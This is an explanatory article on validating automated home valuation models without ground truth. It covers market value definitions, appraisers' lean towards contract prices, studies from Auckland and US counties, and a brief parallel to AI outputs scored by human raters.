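# Validating AI systems without ground truth: home valuation and tasks judged by human raters

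## How homes are valued and why the true value is never observed

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a home's value from data, without an appraiser's judgment. Mortgage companies use AVMs when deciding whether a house is worth enough to secure a loan, and property websites publish AVM estimates. People who rely on an AVM need to know how far off its estimates tend to be. To measure this, a validator compares the estimates for a sample of homes with another figure for each home, called the reference, and summarises the differences. In many fields the reference is ground truth, meaning the validator can treat it as correct. Home valuation has no such reference, and neither do many AI tasks that people grade by judgment.

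Suppose an owner lists a house at $415,000 and a buyer agrees to pay $400,000. This contract price later becomes the sale price, as it usually does. The buyer's lender orders an appraisal, a licensed person's written estimate of the home's market value, which comes to $404,000. An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates $380,000, which is 5.0% below the contract price, 5.9% below the appraisal, and 8.4% below the list price. Few people would measure the model's error against the list price, but choosing between the other two is harder because both are proxies for market value, which is not in the data.

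### Market value

Fannie Mae's *Definition of Market Value* (2025) defines market value as the most probable price a property should bring in a competitive and open market. This definition governs appraisals for the loans that Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company, buys from lenders. It assumes that the buyer and seller have typical motives and good information, the home has had a reasonable time on the market, the buyer pays in cash or on comparable terms, and no special financing or seller's concession has affected the price. European Union law similarly defines market value as the estimated amount for which a property should change hands between a willing buyer and a willing seller who are independent of each other and under no compulsion.

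American appraisers now aim at the most probable price, but a standard terminology from 1975 still defined market value as the highest price, according to *Market Value* (2018), an article in the *Appraisal Journal*. The 1975 terminology also tightened the conditions on the sale and gave "most probable sales price" its own entry.

Market value is the most probable price in a distribution of possible prices. Suppose the same house could go on sale a hundred times on the same day, each time to a different set of buyers. The prices would vary because one buyer might need to move before the school year, another might love the garden, and a third might miss the listing. Market value would be the price around which they cluster. The *Glossary of Terms & Definitions* of the European AVM Alliance, an association of AVM providers, calls this spread "random error" and attributes it to the circumstances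 of the sale and to buyers' preferences and knowledge. The house actually sells once, so the validator sees one price from the distribution and cannot observe where its peak is.

Tax officials, who have to value every home in a county, acknowledge that nobody can observe market value directly. For this reason, the Kansas Division of Property Valuation uses recent qualified sales as indicators of market value in its *Kansas 2025 Real Estate Final Ratio Study Report*, and the Montana Department of Revenue assumes that sale prices represent market values.

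### How an appraiser reaches a figure

Appraisers rely on the sales-comparison method for houses, which *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) breaks into four steps. The appraiser describes the home, finds recent sales of similar homes nearby, adjusts each sale price for that home's differences from the one being valued, and weights the adjusted prices to reach a single value.

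For the $400,000 house, the appraiser might pick three comparable sales:

| Comparable sale | Price | Difference from the house | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $390,000 | 100 square feet smaller | +$10,000 | $400,000 |
| Second | $425,000 | has an extra garage | −$15,000 | $410,000 |
| Third | $398,000 | sold before prices rose by about 1% | +$4,000 | $402,000 |

Weighting the three sales equally gives $404,000. An appraiser who thinks the second sale is the closest match might give it 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, which gives $406,400. Any other weighting gives a value between $400,000 and $410,000, and the method doesn't determine which weighting is right. The appraiser must still enter an exact dollar figure on the appraisal form, even when, as Eriksen and colleagues point out, the appraiser's margin of uncertainty would be wide.

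Appraisers use judgment well before the weighting. Eriksen and colleagues had records of 8,533 foreclosed homes, each valued by two appraisers within six months and not altered in between. Both appraisers graded the home's condition and construction quality on six-point scales. They gave the same condition grade in 55.9% of cases and the same quality grade in 60.1%. The researchers attribute the disagreements largely to confusion about what the categories mean. Adjustments also require judgment. When a comparable sale included a seller's concession, Fannie Mae tells the appraiser to adjust by the market's likely reaction to it rather than mechanically dollar for dollar.

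### How a model reaches a figure

An AVM does the equivalent work from records. Its description of the home comes from databases of floor area, bedrooms, age and location. What happens next depends on the type of model. A comparables-based AVM keeps close to the appraiser's routine: it selects recent sales that resemble the home and corrects their prices for the differences. A hedonic model skips the selection and fits one formula to all the sales in an area, for example

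price = neighbourhood base + $100 × square feet + $15,000 × garages + …

where the software finds the base and the dollar amounts that best reproduce past prices. The appraiser's $10,000 for 100 missing square feet was a judgment about one pair of houses; the formula's $100 per square foot is an average over perhaps thousands of them.

The best-known American AVM is the Zestimate, from the property website Zillow. It uses a neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable weights that an algorithm tunes on past data. Its inputs include county and tax assessor records, feeds from hundreds of listing services and brokerages, and corrections from owners. It can draw on sales from an area as large as a county, so it can value a home in a neighbourhood where nothing has sold lately. Zillow leaves out resales of foreclosed homes because it found they generally sell at a steep discount.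 It publishes estimates for about 116 million homes, each with a range. In Zillow's example, a home has an estimate of $260,503 and a likely sale price between $226,638 and $307,394.

Automated valuation models (AVMs) are objective in the narrow sense that they apply the same arithmetic to every home and no one can pressure them to change the result for a particular deal. The European AVM Alliance calls them entirely objective because no person intervenes once the model is running, but their estimates still depend on the data they are given. If an owner remodels the kitchen and nobody reports the work, the Zestimate does not reflect it, whereas an appraiser who walks through the house sees it at once. A model trained on past prices can also reproduce whatever was wrong with those prices.

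*Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, a rule from six US federal regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA, CFPB and FHFA), requires mortgage lenders and companies that package loans into securities to have controls that ensure a high level of confidence in estimates from automated valuation models (AVMs). These controls must include random sample testing. The rule has applied since 1 October 2025, according to FHFA's notice (2024). Each institution designs its own controls, so its validators must decide what to test the estimates against.

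### Purchase loans, refinancing and property tax

In a purchase, the appraisal comes after the buyer and seller have agreed on a price. The lender bases the loan on the lower of the price and the appraised value, so an appraisal below the contract price can force the buyer to make a larger down payment or renegotiate. In a refinancing, the owner replaces an existing mortgage with a new one, sometimes taking out cash. There is no sale, so the appraiser has no contract price to look at.

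A growing share of loans go through without a new appraisal because Fannie Mae and its counterpart Freddie Mac can waive the requirement. According to the regulators' rule, the lender submits the contract price for a purchase, or its own estimate of value for a refinancing. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac runs that figure through its internal models, which may include an AVM, and offers a waiver if the figure falls within its risk limits. The models are therefore used to check the lender's figure, not to set the home's official value.

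That decision also depends on human appraisals. *Value Acceptance* (2026), Fannie Mae's current rules on waivers, generally requires the company's system to find an earlier appraisal of the same property in its database. Fannie Mae offers no waiver if its software flagged that appraisal as too high.

The Appraisal Institute's *Appraisals in 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the appraisers' professional body, reports how often each route occurred in February 2026, using data from the American Enterprise Institute's Housing Center:

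| Type of loan | Appraisal (Freddie Mac / Fannie Mae) | Waiver (Freddie Mac / Fannie Mae) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 77.6% / 85.7% | 19.9% / 11.4% |
| Refinancing with cash out | 70.8% / 73.4% | 27.3% / 20.5% |
| Refinancing without cash out | 50.6% / 49.1% | 47.6% / 47.4% |

Most of the remaining loans used a middle route, in which someone collects data on the property but no appraiser values it. In March the overall waiver share rose to 28%, still well below the peak of nearly 50% in the refinancing boom of 2021, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026). The institute has an interest in the issue because each waiver means one less appraisal for its members. Still, it gives a plausible explanation for why waivers are more common in refinancing, which is that these borrowers tend to owe less relative to the home's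 value and have a payment record, and their homes are already in the databases. Bosshardt and Doerner, researchers at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, also found that waivers were more common among refinance loans and less risky borrowers.

Models replace appraisers most often in refinancing, where no sale price exists to test them against. Validators therefore have to use results from homes that sold to estimate how accurate the models are on homes that did not sell.

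For property tax, a county values all its homes at once, usually with software and often with some input from appraisers, and may update the values only every year or every few years. State officials then check those values with a ratio study, which divides the county's value for each recently sold home by its sale price. Under the Washington Administrative Code, the state must add appraisals where a county has too few sales, so some counties are checked against sale prices alone and others partly against appraisals.

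### Notation and measures of error

Let V stand for a home's market value, P for its sale price, A for its appraisal and M for the model's estimate. Each of the last three equals market value plus an error of its own:

P = V + e_P

A = V + e_A

M = V + e_M

The validator wants e_M but can only subtract one observed number from another. Subtracting the sale price from the estimate gives

M − P = e_M − e_P

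so V cancels, and what remains mixes the model's error with the reference's. For the house above, M − P is −$20,000. If market value was $385,000, the buyer overpaid by $15,000 and the model missed by only $5,000. If it was $420,000, the buyer got a bargain and the model missed by $40,000, twice what the test shows. The four numbers in the file fit both stories equally well.

Across many homes, error has two parts. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of individual errors around that average. Reference prices can have both, just as a model's estimates can. If sale prices are noisy but right on average, their errors largely cancel over thousands of homes, and the validator can still measure the model's bias. A larger sample doesn't correct for biased prices, so the measurement becomes more precise but stays wrong. Noise in the reference also remains in measures of scatter, however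 many homes the validator adds.

Practitioners measure errors in percentages because a $20,000 error matters more on a cheap house than on an expensive one. The percentage error is (M − R) / R, where M is the model's valuation and R is the reference value used in the test. If five homes have errors of −5%, −2%, +1%, +3% and +12%, the mean error is +1.8% and the median is +1%. The European AVM Alliance prefers the median as a measure of bias because a few bad references can shift the mean a lot.

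The median absolute percentage error is the middle home's error, ignoring sign, when the homes are ordered from the most accurate estimate to the least. Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained* recommends this ordering. The median here is 3%, and four out of five estimates (80%) are within 10% of the reference.

In July 2025, Zillow reported that its estimates for homes not on the market had a median absolute error of 7.01% against later sale prices, with 62.71% of estimates within 10%. For homes on the market, where the model can also use the listing, the figures were 1.83% and 95.39%. Neither measure is enough alone, since a model that undervalued every home by exactly 7% would have nearly the same median error as Zillow's off-market estimates, yet all its estimates would fall within 10%.

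Errors in the reference also affect both measures. Suppose half of all sales close more than 3% away from market value. A model that matched market value exactly every time would then show a median absolute error of about 3% against sale prices. But a model that reproduced every appraiser's mistakes would show zero error against appraisals, because e_M and e_A would be equal and cancel out. Error that two sources have in common is called shared error.

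### The circle of references

Researchers who study valuation have had to choose from the same few references. *Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024), a study from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, compares each purchase appraisal with the contract price. Jackson says explicitly that this treats the contract price as the "true value", and defends the assumption on the ground that a willing buyer and a willing seller negotiated the price on the open market.

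Refinance appraisals have no contract price to be checked against, so some researchers compare them with AVM estimates instead. Jackson doubts that an AVM estimate should be treated as the true value, because models generally do worse where data are scarce, as they are for very cheap homes. Eriksen and colleagues had similarly objected that when a researcher's model estimate differs from an appraisal, the model may be wrong because it may be missing something about the house.

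AVMs also need a reference value to be tested against. The European AVM Alliance advises against calling it the "true value", a term it considers subjective, and recommends "benchmark value" instead. The benchmark is a sale price or a human valuation, often depending on local custom, but the Alliance still intends it to represent the correct market value.

A validator may check a refinancing appraisal against an automated valuation model (AVM), the AVM against the sale prices of other homes, and the appraisals for those sales against their contract prices, even though appraisers are known to lean towards those prices. Sale prices are stronger evidence than estimates because they record what somebody actually paid, but they have flaws too. Agreement between any two of these sources is weak evidence of accuracy until the validator knows how much error they share.

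AI systems that summarise documents or answer open-ended questions pose a similar problem. No instrument measures how good a summary is, so developers rely on raters, people who score or label the output. In the notation above, V is now the quality of the summary, A is the rater's score, which equals V plus the rater's error, and M is the score from an automated grader that does the same task as the rater. A rater who sees someone else's score first may give a score closer to it, much as an appraiser's estimate may move towards a contract price. A grader trained on raters' scores can learn their mistakes along with their standards, and its scores will then closely match theirs and be wrong in the same places.

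## Deciding what the model is supposed to estimate

Sellers, lenders and tax officials need different measures of a home's value. An automated valuation model (AVM) that estimates one of them well can be far off on another, so a validator has to decide which one the model should estimate before looking for a reference.

### Five possible targets

A seller, or a company that buys homes to resell, wants to forecast the price of a particular sale. That price depends not only on the house but also on how much the buyer wants it, how soon the owner has to move, and how well each of them bargains.

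Nobody who values the house beforehand has that information. An appraiser or an AVM can at best use what is known before the sale to estimate the expected price, averaged over the buyers who might turn up. This is close to market value as defined in *International Valuation Standards* (2024), a set of rules from the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC) that apply where a law, a professional body or a contract adopts them. The definition excludes anything that only a specific buyer or owner would gain from the property, and it rules out hindsight. It refers to the most probable price, which is the peak of the distribution of possible prices, whereas the expected price is their average. The two are equal if prices are spread evenly around the peak, but the average is higher if a few buyers overpay by a lot.

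A lender cares about what it could recover if the borrower stopped paying. One measure of this is liquidation value, the amount a sale would raise if the seller had to sell by a specific date. IVSC warns that nobody can realistically estimate a forced-sale price without knowing what constrains the seller and why. A lender may also worry that prices across the whole market are too high. Crosby (2025), in *Bank lending valuations*, a guide from the surveyors' body RICS, explains that rising prices justify higher valuations, which justify bigger loans, and that loans made late in a boom are the most likely to default. According to IVSC's *Prudential Property Value*, the Basel Committee, which sets international guidance for bank regulators, published criteria to address this in December 2017. The lender's value must exclude expected price rises and allow for the chance that today's price is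 well above a sustainable one. Crosby concludes that in practice this means using the lower of market value and a long-term value, which analysts estimate from past market-wide trends. Some countries have left these criteria out or kept plain market value.

A tax office needs values that divide the bill fairly. Auckland Council's *How general property rating valuations work* explains that revaluing the city's property does not change the total the council collects, only each owner's share. The division is therefore fair if the office values every home at the same fraction of market value. If all its figures are 10% too low, nobody overpays, but if it then corrects the figure for just one home, that home's owner pays more than their fair share.

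Someone investigating discrimination may want a fifth number, the price a home would fetch if buyers did not mark it down because of the race of its owner or neighbours. Market value, by contrast, includes any discount that buyers in general apply, because IVSC's hypothetical buyer purchases in the current market, not an imaginary one. Ordinary sales do not reveal the price without discrimination, so researchers have to estimate it indirectly.

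Suppose the true figures for the house that sold for $400,000, which the AVM valued at $380,000, were these:

| Target | Figure for this house | Error of the $380,000 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of this sale | $400,000 | −5.0% |
| Price expected from pre-sale information | $385,000 | −1.3% |
| Proceeds of a quick sale by the lender | $330,000 | +15.2% |
| Fair tax base, if the county values other homes at 90% of market value | $346,500 | +9.7% |
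| Price in a market without discrimination | $420,000 | −9.5% |

As an estimate of market value, $380,000 is nearly right. The buyer may have paid $15,000 extra for the garden, which the model could not have predicted from any database. But a lender that counted on recovering $380,000 would be $50,000 short, and the owner's tax bill, if based on that figure, would be almost 10% too high. Adjusting the model to match the sale price would make both errors worse.

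### International standards on AVMs

Under the IVSC standards in force since January 2025, no AVM can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgement.

IVSC plans to widen this rule in 2028. Its *IVS Exposure Draft Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explicitly extends the rule to all valuation models and requires the valuer to apply professional scepticism (a questioning attitude to the evidence) as well as judgement. The draft ties both terms to "the valuer" because IVSC believes AI cannot currently exercise either. It also deletes IVSC's definition of an AVM, on the grounds that newer automated systems have replaced most AVMs and attention has shifted to AI. A valuer who uses a tool whose reasoning nobody can readily explain or verify remains responsible for the result and must put the model through quality controls. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 April 2026.

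An AVM can still estimate market value under these rules. But a valuer who relies on one has to judge whether it suits the intended use, and can't do that without knowing what it estimates.

### The Auckland study

Yiu and Cheung (2026), in *Why Market Prices May Not Be the Best Benchmark*, argue that sale prices are the wrong reference for an AVM when the target is market value. Let I_V be the information available when someone values a home. At the moment of sale there is more information, including the buyer's identity, preferences, finances and bargaining. Yiu and Cheung write the price as

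P = V + ε, where V = E[P | I_V] and E[ε | I_V] = 0

E[P | I_V] is the average price to expect given the pre-sale information, and ε is the amount the particular buyer adds to or subtracts from that average. Even a perfect AVM would miss the sale price by ε, so Yiu and Cheung do not count such misses as valuation errors. Because appraisers cannot predict ε either, Yiu and Cheung recommend appraisals as the main reference for market value, and would prefer to train AVMs on appraisals too.

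To test the idea, they took 16,728 homes sold in Auckland in 2024. Each had an AVM estimate that Quotable Value (QV), a valuation company, made early that year, and a "capital value", the figure the council uses for property tax. They proposed three hypotheses:

- The AVM's error against sale prices varies with buyer characteristics that nobody can observe in advance.
- Its error against appraisals does not.
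- The association is stronger for prices than for appraisals.

Yiu and Cheung chose gender as the characteristic. New Zealand's property records contain buyers' names but not their gender, so they had ChatGPT-4 sort the names into single women, single men, mixed groups, all-female groups, all-male groups and companies. They checked the method on company directors whose gender was on record, and it was right for 94.1% of women and 95.9% of men. They then removed incomplete records, names the software could not classify, nine extremely cheap sales and all company purchases, which left 8,692 sales. The AVM's estimates differed from the sale price by 13.3% on average and from the council value by 8.9%.

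The main regressions cover the 6,954 sales to single women, single men and mixed groups. They relate the size of the AVM's percentage error, ignoring its sign, to the type of buyer and the number of buyers, after allowing for bedrooms, floor area, land area and year built. The coefficients, in percentage points, were:

| Buyer characteristic | Error against sale price | Error against council value | Difference between the two |
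|---|---|---|---|
| Single man (compared with a mixed group) | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| Single woman (compared with a mixed group) | +7 | +0.3 (not significant) | +7 |
| Each additional buyer | +7 | +0.7 (not significant) | +7 |

In a larger sample that included purchases by companies, errors for those purchases were 16 points larger when measured against sale prices. When measured against council values, they were 3 points larger, and that difference was not significant.

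Yiu and Cheung take these results as support for their argument, but the second hypothesis holds only in part, because the coefficient for single men stays significant against council values. The 7 to 9 points also overstate the difference between single buyers and couples, because they are the difference between a single buyer and a mixed-gender group of one, which cannot exist. A couple has one more buyer, which adds 7 points to its expected error, so the gap shrinks to about 2 points for single men and disappears for single women.

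Extreme cases may also matter. The largest error among the 8,692 sales was over 3,500% of the sale price, and one such sale among the 1,159 to single women would raise that group's average error by 3 percentage points. The regressions also can't show whether any group pays more or less than another, because they ignore the sign of the error. They can show at most that prices are more scattered around the AVM's estimates for some buyers than for others.

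### Are appraisals the better reference?

Yiu and Cheung's own equation supports the use of sale prices. Because the buyer effects average to zero, they cancel out over many sales, and prices still reveal the model's bias. Prices also rank models correctly. The model's estimate M uses only pre-sale information, so its errors are uncorrelated with ε, and

E[(M − P)²] = E[(M − V)²] + E[ε²]

The last term is the same for every model, so the model closest to market value will also be closest to sale prices if the sample is large enough. For the same reason, a model trained to minimise squared error against prices learns to estimate V, given enough data.

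Suppose one model typically misses market value by 4% and another by 6%, and buyer effects are typically 10%, all measured as the square root of the average squared error. Against sale prices, the two models' errors are √(4² + 10²) = 10.8% and √(6² + 10²) = 11.7%. Buyer effects narrow the gap, but the first model still has the smaller error. Now suppose appraisals also miss market value by 6% and the second model reproduces the appraisers' errors exactly. Its error against appraisals is 0%. The first model's errors are unrelated to the appraisers', so its error against appraisals is √(4² + 6²) = 7.2%, and the validator picks the less accurate model.

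The Auckland comparison may have this problem. QV made the AVM and, according to Auckland Council, also produced the 2024 council values with another company, Opteon. Yiu and Cheung treat these values as professional appraisals, but the valuers applied standard methods to many homes at once, using sale prices of similar properties around 1 May 2024, rather than appraising each home individually. This is normal in New Zealand, where QV holds 89% of council contracts, according to *Improving the quality of property sales data to enhance rating valuations*, a government impact statement.

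The AVM and the council values may therefore depend on the same property records and many of the same sales. If the records omit a new kitchen, both figures will be too low, but a buyer who has walked through the house will pay for it. The AVM will then look less accurate against sale prices than against council values, even if all buyers are alike. If single people or companies more often buy homes with features the records omit, these omissions could produce the coefficients in the table. Yiu and Cheung acknowledge having no data on renovation quality or nearby amenities.

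Timing may also explain some of the difference. The council values are all as of 1 May 2024, but the sales took place throughout the year, and NZ Herald reported that Auckland's average property value fell 2% between May and the start of October. Yiu and Cheung say their regression results held when they added controls for time, but their comparison of average errors does not control for it.

It is also doubtful that the council values were free of information from the sales. Opteon's *Auckland Council Revaluation Forms March 2024* (2024) announced fieldwork from February to September, including inspections of recently sold properties. According to NZ Herald, the council then postponed publication to early 2025 because the official who audits the values wanted more work done. The valuers could therefore have known a home's March sale price before they settled its council value. That knowledge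 would pull the council value towards the sale price, so it does not explain the closer match with the AVM. But it undermines the claim that both figures rest only on pre-sale information.

Someone with the study's data could look for shared error by comparing the homes QV valued for the council with those Opteon valued. If the AVM matched council values much better for QV's homes, the likely reason would be that QV produced both values. Using only sales close to 1 May would remove most of the timing problem. Until someone runs these checks, the study is weak evidence for preferring appraisals. The IVSC, whose definition of market value Yiu and Cheung want to respect, generally considers prices from an active market the strongest evidence of value.

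### When biased prices still make tax fairer

Buyer effects are easier to handle when they average to zero. But prices can also be systematically too low in some neighbourhoods, and Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* that tax assessors should move their valuations closer to sale prices even then.

Their data cover 26 million sales in 2,844 US counties from 2018 to 2023. They measure accuracy by the average percentage gap between a home's assessed value and its sale price. They call an assessment unfair if it is regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay tax on a larger share of their home's price. One measure is the price-related differential, which divides the average ratio of assessed value to price by the ratio of total assessed value to total price. A differential above 1.03 counts as regressive. If a county values a $100,000 home at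 $110,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, the average ratio is 1.00 and the ratio of the totals is 0.93, so the differential is 1.07 and the assessments are regressive.

More accurate assessments do not necessarily make a property tax fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can make the county's values both more accurate and more regressive, because they mostly lower the assessments of expensive homes that were overvalued.

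Accuracy and fairness rarely conflicted in the simulations. For each of 2,059 counties, Smith and colleagues built one model with three property characteristics and a second with up to 12 additional characteristics. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In another test, they added Census data on neighbourhoods to counties' existing assessments. Of the 238 counties with significant changes, 229 improved on both measures.

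Noise in sale prices distorts these fairness measures a little. A buyer who overpays raises the price and lowers the ratio of assessed value to price, so a county whose assessments matched market value exactly would still look slightly regressive. The distortion should matter less when two models are compared on the same sales, as they were here.

For neighbourhoods where discrimination lowers prices, the argument depends on whether the assessor values homes above or below their sale price. Suppose a home would sell for $200,000 in a market without discrimination but sells for $170,000, and the county values it at $190,000. With a 1% tax, the owner pays $1,900. The assessment is 5% below the price without discrimination, but $20,000 above the actual sale price. Smith and colleagues call this a double penalty, since the home sells for less and the owner pays tax at a higher effective rate.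 Lowering the assessment to $170,000 cuts the bill to $1,700, although the owner still gets $30,000 less for the home than without discrimination. If the county had valued the home at $160,000, changing the assessment to $170,000 would have raised the tax.

Their simulations suggest that the errors usually run in the direction required for the argument to hold. Adding Census data lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. These are neighbourhood averages, so they do not show what happens to individual Black owners.

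If the owner wanted to refinance, a lender relying on a valuation of $170,000 would offer a smaller loan. The same estimate can therefore make the tax fairer but pass discrimination on to the mortgage. Appraisals would not necessarily solve this, because a valuer who works from nearby sales will reproduce any discount attached to the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is public information before the sale, so that discount belongs to V in Yiu and Cheung's equation.

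### Writing down the target

IVSC requires the valuer and client to agree in writing on the intended use, the valuation date, the definition of value and the main assumptions. A validator can do something similar before choosing a reference:

1. Name the decision that depends on the estimate, and who loses if it is too high or too low.
2. Describe the sale the estimate refers to, including its date, the time on the market, and any pressure on the buyer or seller.
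3. List the information the model may use and set a cut-off date for it.
4. Decide which influences on price belong in the target. Possible cases are one buyer's taste, a seller's hurry and a discount across a whole neighbourhood.
5. List the available references. For each one, note who produced it and from what data, how it differs from the target, and whether those differences should average out.

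For a lender refinancing the $400,000 house a year after the purchase, the target might be "the most probable price on 1 March, after normal marketing, to a buyer with no special attachment to the house, given records up to 28 February, with any neighbourhood discount included". The old sale price differs from this target by a year of market movement and whatever extra the buyer paid for the garden. Averaging across many homes should cancel out such extra payments, but the validator has to adjust for the market movement. The old appraisal of $404,000 is just as out of date, and the appraiser knew the contract price.

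## Checking human appraisals before using them as the reference

The appraiser who valued the $400,000 house at $404,000 had read the purchase contract, as appraisers for purchase loans normally do, and so knew the price. This is leakage, in which the person or model under test receives information about the reference before making the estimate. If appraisers lean towards the contract price, a validator learns little about how good they are by comparing their appraisals with contract prices, and the appraisals are also a poor reference for an AVM.

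### Two appraisals of the same home

To measure how the contract price affects an appraisal, a researcher needs another appraisal of the same home by someone who has not seen that price. Fannie Mae has such appraisals because, when it owns a home after a foreclosure, it hires a local appraiser to help market the property. This appraiser does not know the contract price. Once a buyer signs a contract, the buyer's lender orders its own appraisal from someone who is told the price. Eriksen and colleagues studied 8,533 homes that went through this process between 2012 and 2015. The two appraisals were 82 days apart on average.

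| Appraisal compared with the contract price | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| At or above it | 44.7% | 92.7% |
| Exactly equal to it | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Within 10% of it | 60.6% | 84.3% |
| Average difference | −1.0% | +4.0% |

In the 2016 draft, the informed appraisals were on average 5.7% higher than the blind ones, or 4.2% higher after adjusting for the rise in local prices between the two dates. In the version published in 2020, Eriksen and colleagues give a range of 4.2% to 8.3%.

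Informed appraisers also described the homes more favourably, by 0.3 of a grade for condition and 0.1 for construction quality. Adjusting for differences in the descriptions reduces the 4.2% to 3.1%. But this adjustment may remove part of the effect, because knowing the price could have led appraisers to describe the homes more generously.

Most of the disagreement about grades was noise. The agreement rates of 55.9% for condition and 60.1% for quality overstate how consistently the appraisers graded, because most homes fall into one or two grades. The study's tables imply that appraisers who assigned the same mix of grades at random would have agreed 47% of the time on condition and 55% on quality. The two appraisers even reported different numbers of bedrooms for 8.7% of the homes.

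### How an appraisal reaches the contract price

Eriksen and colleagues followed the figures through each step of the sales-comparison method. The table gives the share of homes for which each figure was at or above the contract price.

| Figure | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the comparable sales | 67.7% | 80.7% |
| Average after adjustments | 54.1% | 82.2% |
| Final appraisal | 44.7% | 92.7% |

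Both groups started with comparables that mostly cost more than the home, because foreclosed homes are often the cheapest in their neighbourhood. Blind appraisers corrected for this, and their figures moved down towards an even split around a price they had never seen. The informed appraisers' figures moved up. (The draft's text gives 44.1% for the blind appraisers' adjusted averages, but its chart shows 45.9% below the contract price, which leaves 54.1%.)

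Bias in the choice of comparables is hard to prove. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues studied 6.5 million purchase appraisals from 2013 to 2017 in *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*. On average, appraisers reported about 35 candidate sales per home and used 3.9 of them, but the data don't show why they rejected the rest.

Mayer and Nothaft (2022) found in *Appraisal overvaluation* that appraisers were more likely to adjust cheaper comparables upwards than expensive ones downwards. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* reports that, when the contract price is above an AVM estimate, some appraisers also seem to understate a comparable's features, which justifies a larger upward adjustment.

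Appraisers also have to allow for price changes since each comparable sold. Fannie Mae requires evidence whether or not they make this time adjustment. In *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*, Doerner and Susin (2024) calculated what nearly a million purchase appraisals would have been without time adjustments. Appraisers had made an adjustment in 65% of cases where the value would otherwise have fallen short of the contract price, but in only 5% of cases where it would have reached that price anyway.

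Many of these adjustments were probably correct. Prices rose for most of the period, and Doerner and Susin estimate that 53% of homes had at least one comparable whose price needed adjusting by more than 5%. But appraisers made time adjustments for only 17% of homes. The bias arises because appraisers made a legitimate correction mainly when it helped them reach the contract price.

Weighting provides the clearest evidence, because by that step the appraiser has already adjusted for the differences between the homes. Suppose the three adjusted prices for a home are $390,000, $400,000 and $404,000. Equal weights give $398,000, but weights of 20%, 30% and 50% give exactly $400,000, and nothing on the form looks wrong. In the 6.5 million appraisals, appraisers chose a value higher than the equally weighted average about 26% of the time when that average was up to 1% above the contract price,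 and 94% of the time when it was up to 1% below.

Appraisers can have good reasons to weight sales unequally, such as favoring the nearest or most similar sale. Eriksen and colleagues controlled for both, as well as for rounding and each appraiser's habits, and the jump remained. Weighting raised the share of appraisals at or above the contract price from 74.8% to 92.1%, a difference of more than 1.1 million homes. In the published version, *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019) call this an additional 23%, which is the increase relative to 74.8%.

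*Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Kenney and colleagues, 2021) describes setting appraisals equal to the contract price as a loss of information. Suppose two homes are each under contract for $400,000, and appraisers who didn't know the price would have valued them at $370,000 and $398,000. If both appraisals come back at $400,000, the lender can't tell which buyer probably overpaid.

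### Why informed appraisals look accurate

Measured against the contract price, informed appraisers look much better at their job than blind ones, with 84.3% of their appraisals within 10% compared with 60.6%. But they had seen the answer. To see how this distorts the test, let B be the value an appraiser would reach blind, C the contract price, and w the weight the appraiser gives to C:

A = (1 − w)B + wC

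A − C = (1 − w)(B − C)

The more weight an appraiser gives the contract price, the smaller the measured error between the appraisal and that price, whether or not the price is close to market value. Suppose market value is $385,000, the appraiser's own estimate is $380,000 and the contract price is $400,000. If the appraiser gives the contract price a weight of 75%, the appraisal is $395,000. The error against the contract price falls from $20,000 to $5,000, while the error against market value rises from $5,000 to $10,000.

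Knowing the contract price can also make an appraisal more accurate, since the price is evidence of what the home is worth. If blind estimates typically miss market value by 8%, contract prices typically miss it by 6%, and the two errors are unrelated, the most accurate weighted average puts 64% of the weight on the contract price and typically misses by 4.8%. A lender might reasonably prefer an appraisal of this kind. But for a validator who already has the contract price, it is not an independent second opinion, because nearly two-thirds of its weight is on that same price.

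If appraisers had simply averaged the two figures, 55.3% of informed appraisals would have been below the contract price, the same share as among blind appraisals, because in the equation above A is below C whenever B is. In fact, only 7.3% of informed appraisals were below it. Knowing the contract price therefore raised low values much more strongly than it lowered high ones.

This makes it hard to compare appraisers with AVMs. Among the 6.5 million purchases, 89.1% of appraisals were within 5% of the contract price, compared with 40.9% of estimates from Fannie Mae's own AVM. Appraisers have visited the home, but they have also seen the contract price, and these figures don't separate the two advantages. Using the informed appraisals as the reference instead would favour any AVM that takes the list price or contract price as an input.

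### Limits of the foreclosure data

Foreclosed homes are unusual, with an average contract price of $156,359, about half the average for all purchases. Eriksen and colleagues therefore looked at all 3.75 million purchase appraisals in their database and found that 92.4% were at or above the contract price, almost the same share as for the foreclosed homes. This suggests that informed appraisers behave similarly on ordinary sales, but those sales had no blind appraisals for comparison.

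The 4.2% effect may be too high for ordinary homes. Across all purchases, the average appraisal was only about 1% above the average contract price, compared with about 3% for the foreclosed homes.

The two appraisers also had different jobs: one helped Fannie Mae sell a home, and the other told the lender whether the home was worth enough to secure a loan. Blind appraisers used 6.4 comparables on average and informed appraisers used 3.8, which suggests their instructions differed. If appraisers are more cautious when they work for a seller who wants a quick sale, the difference in purpose accounts for part of the 4.2%.

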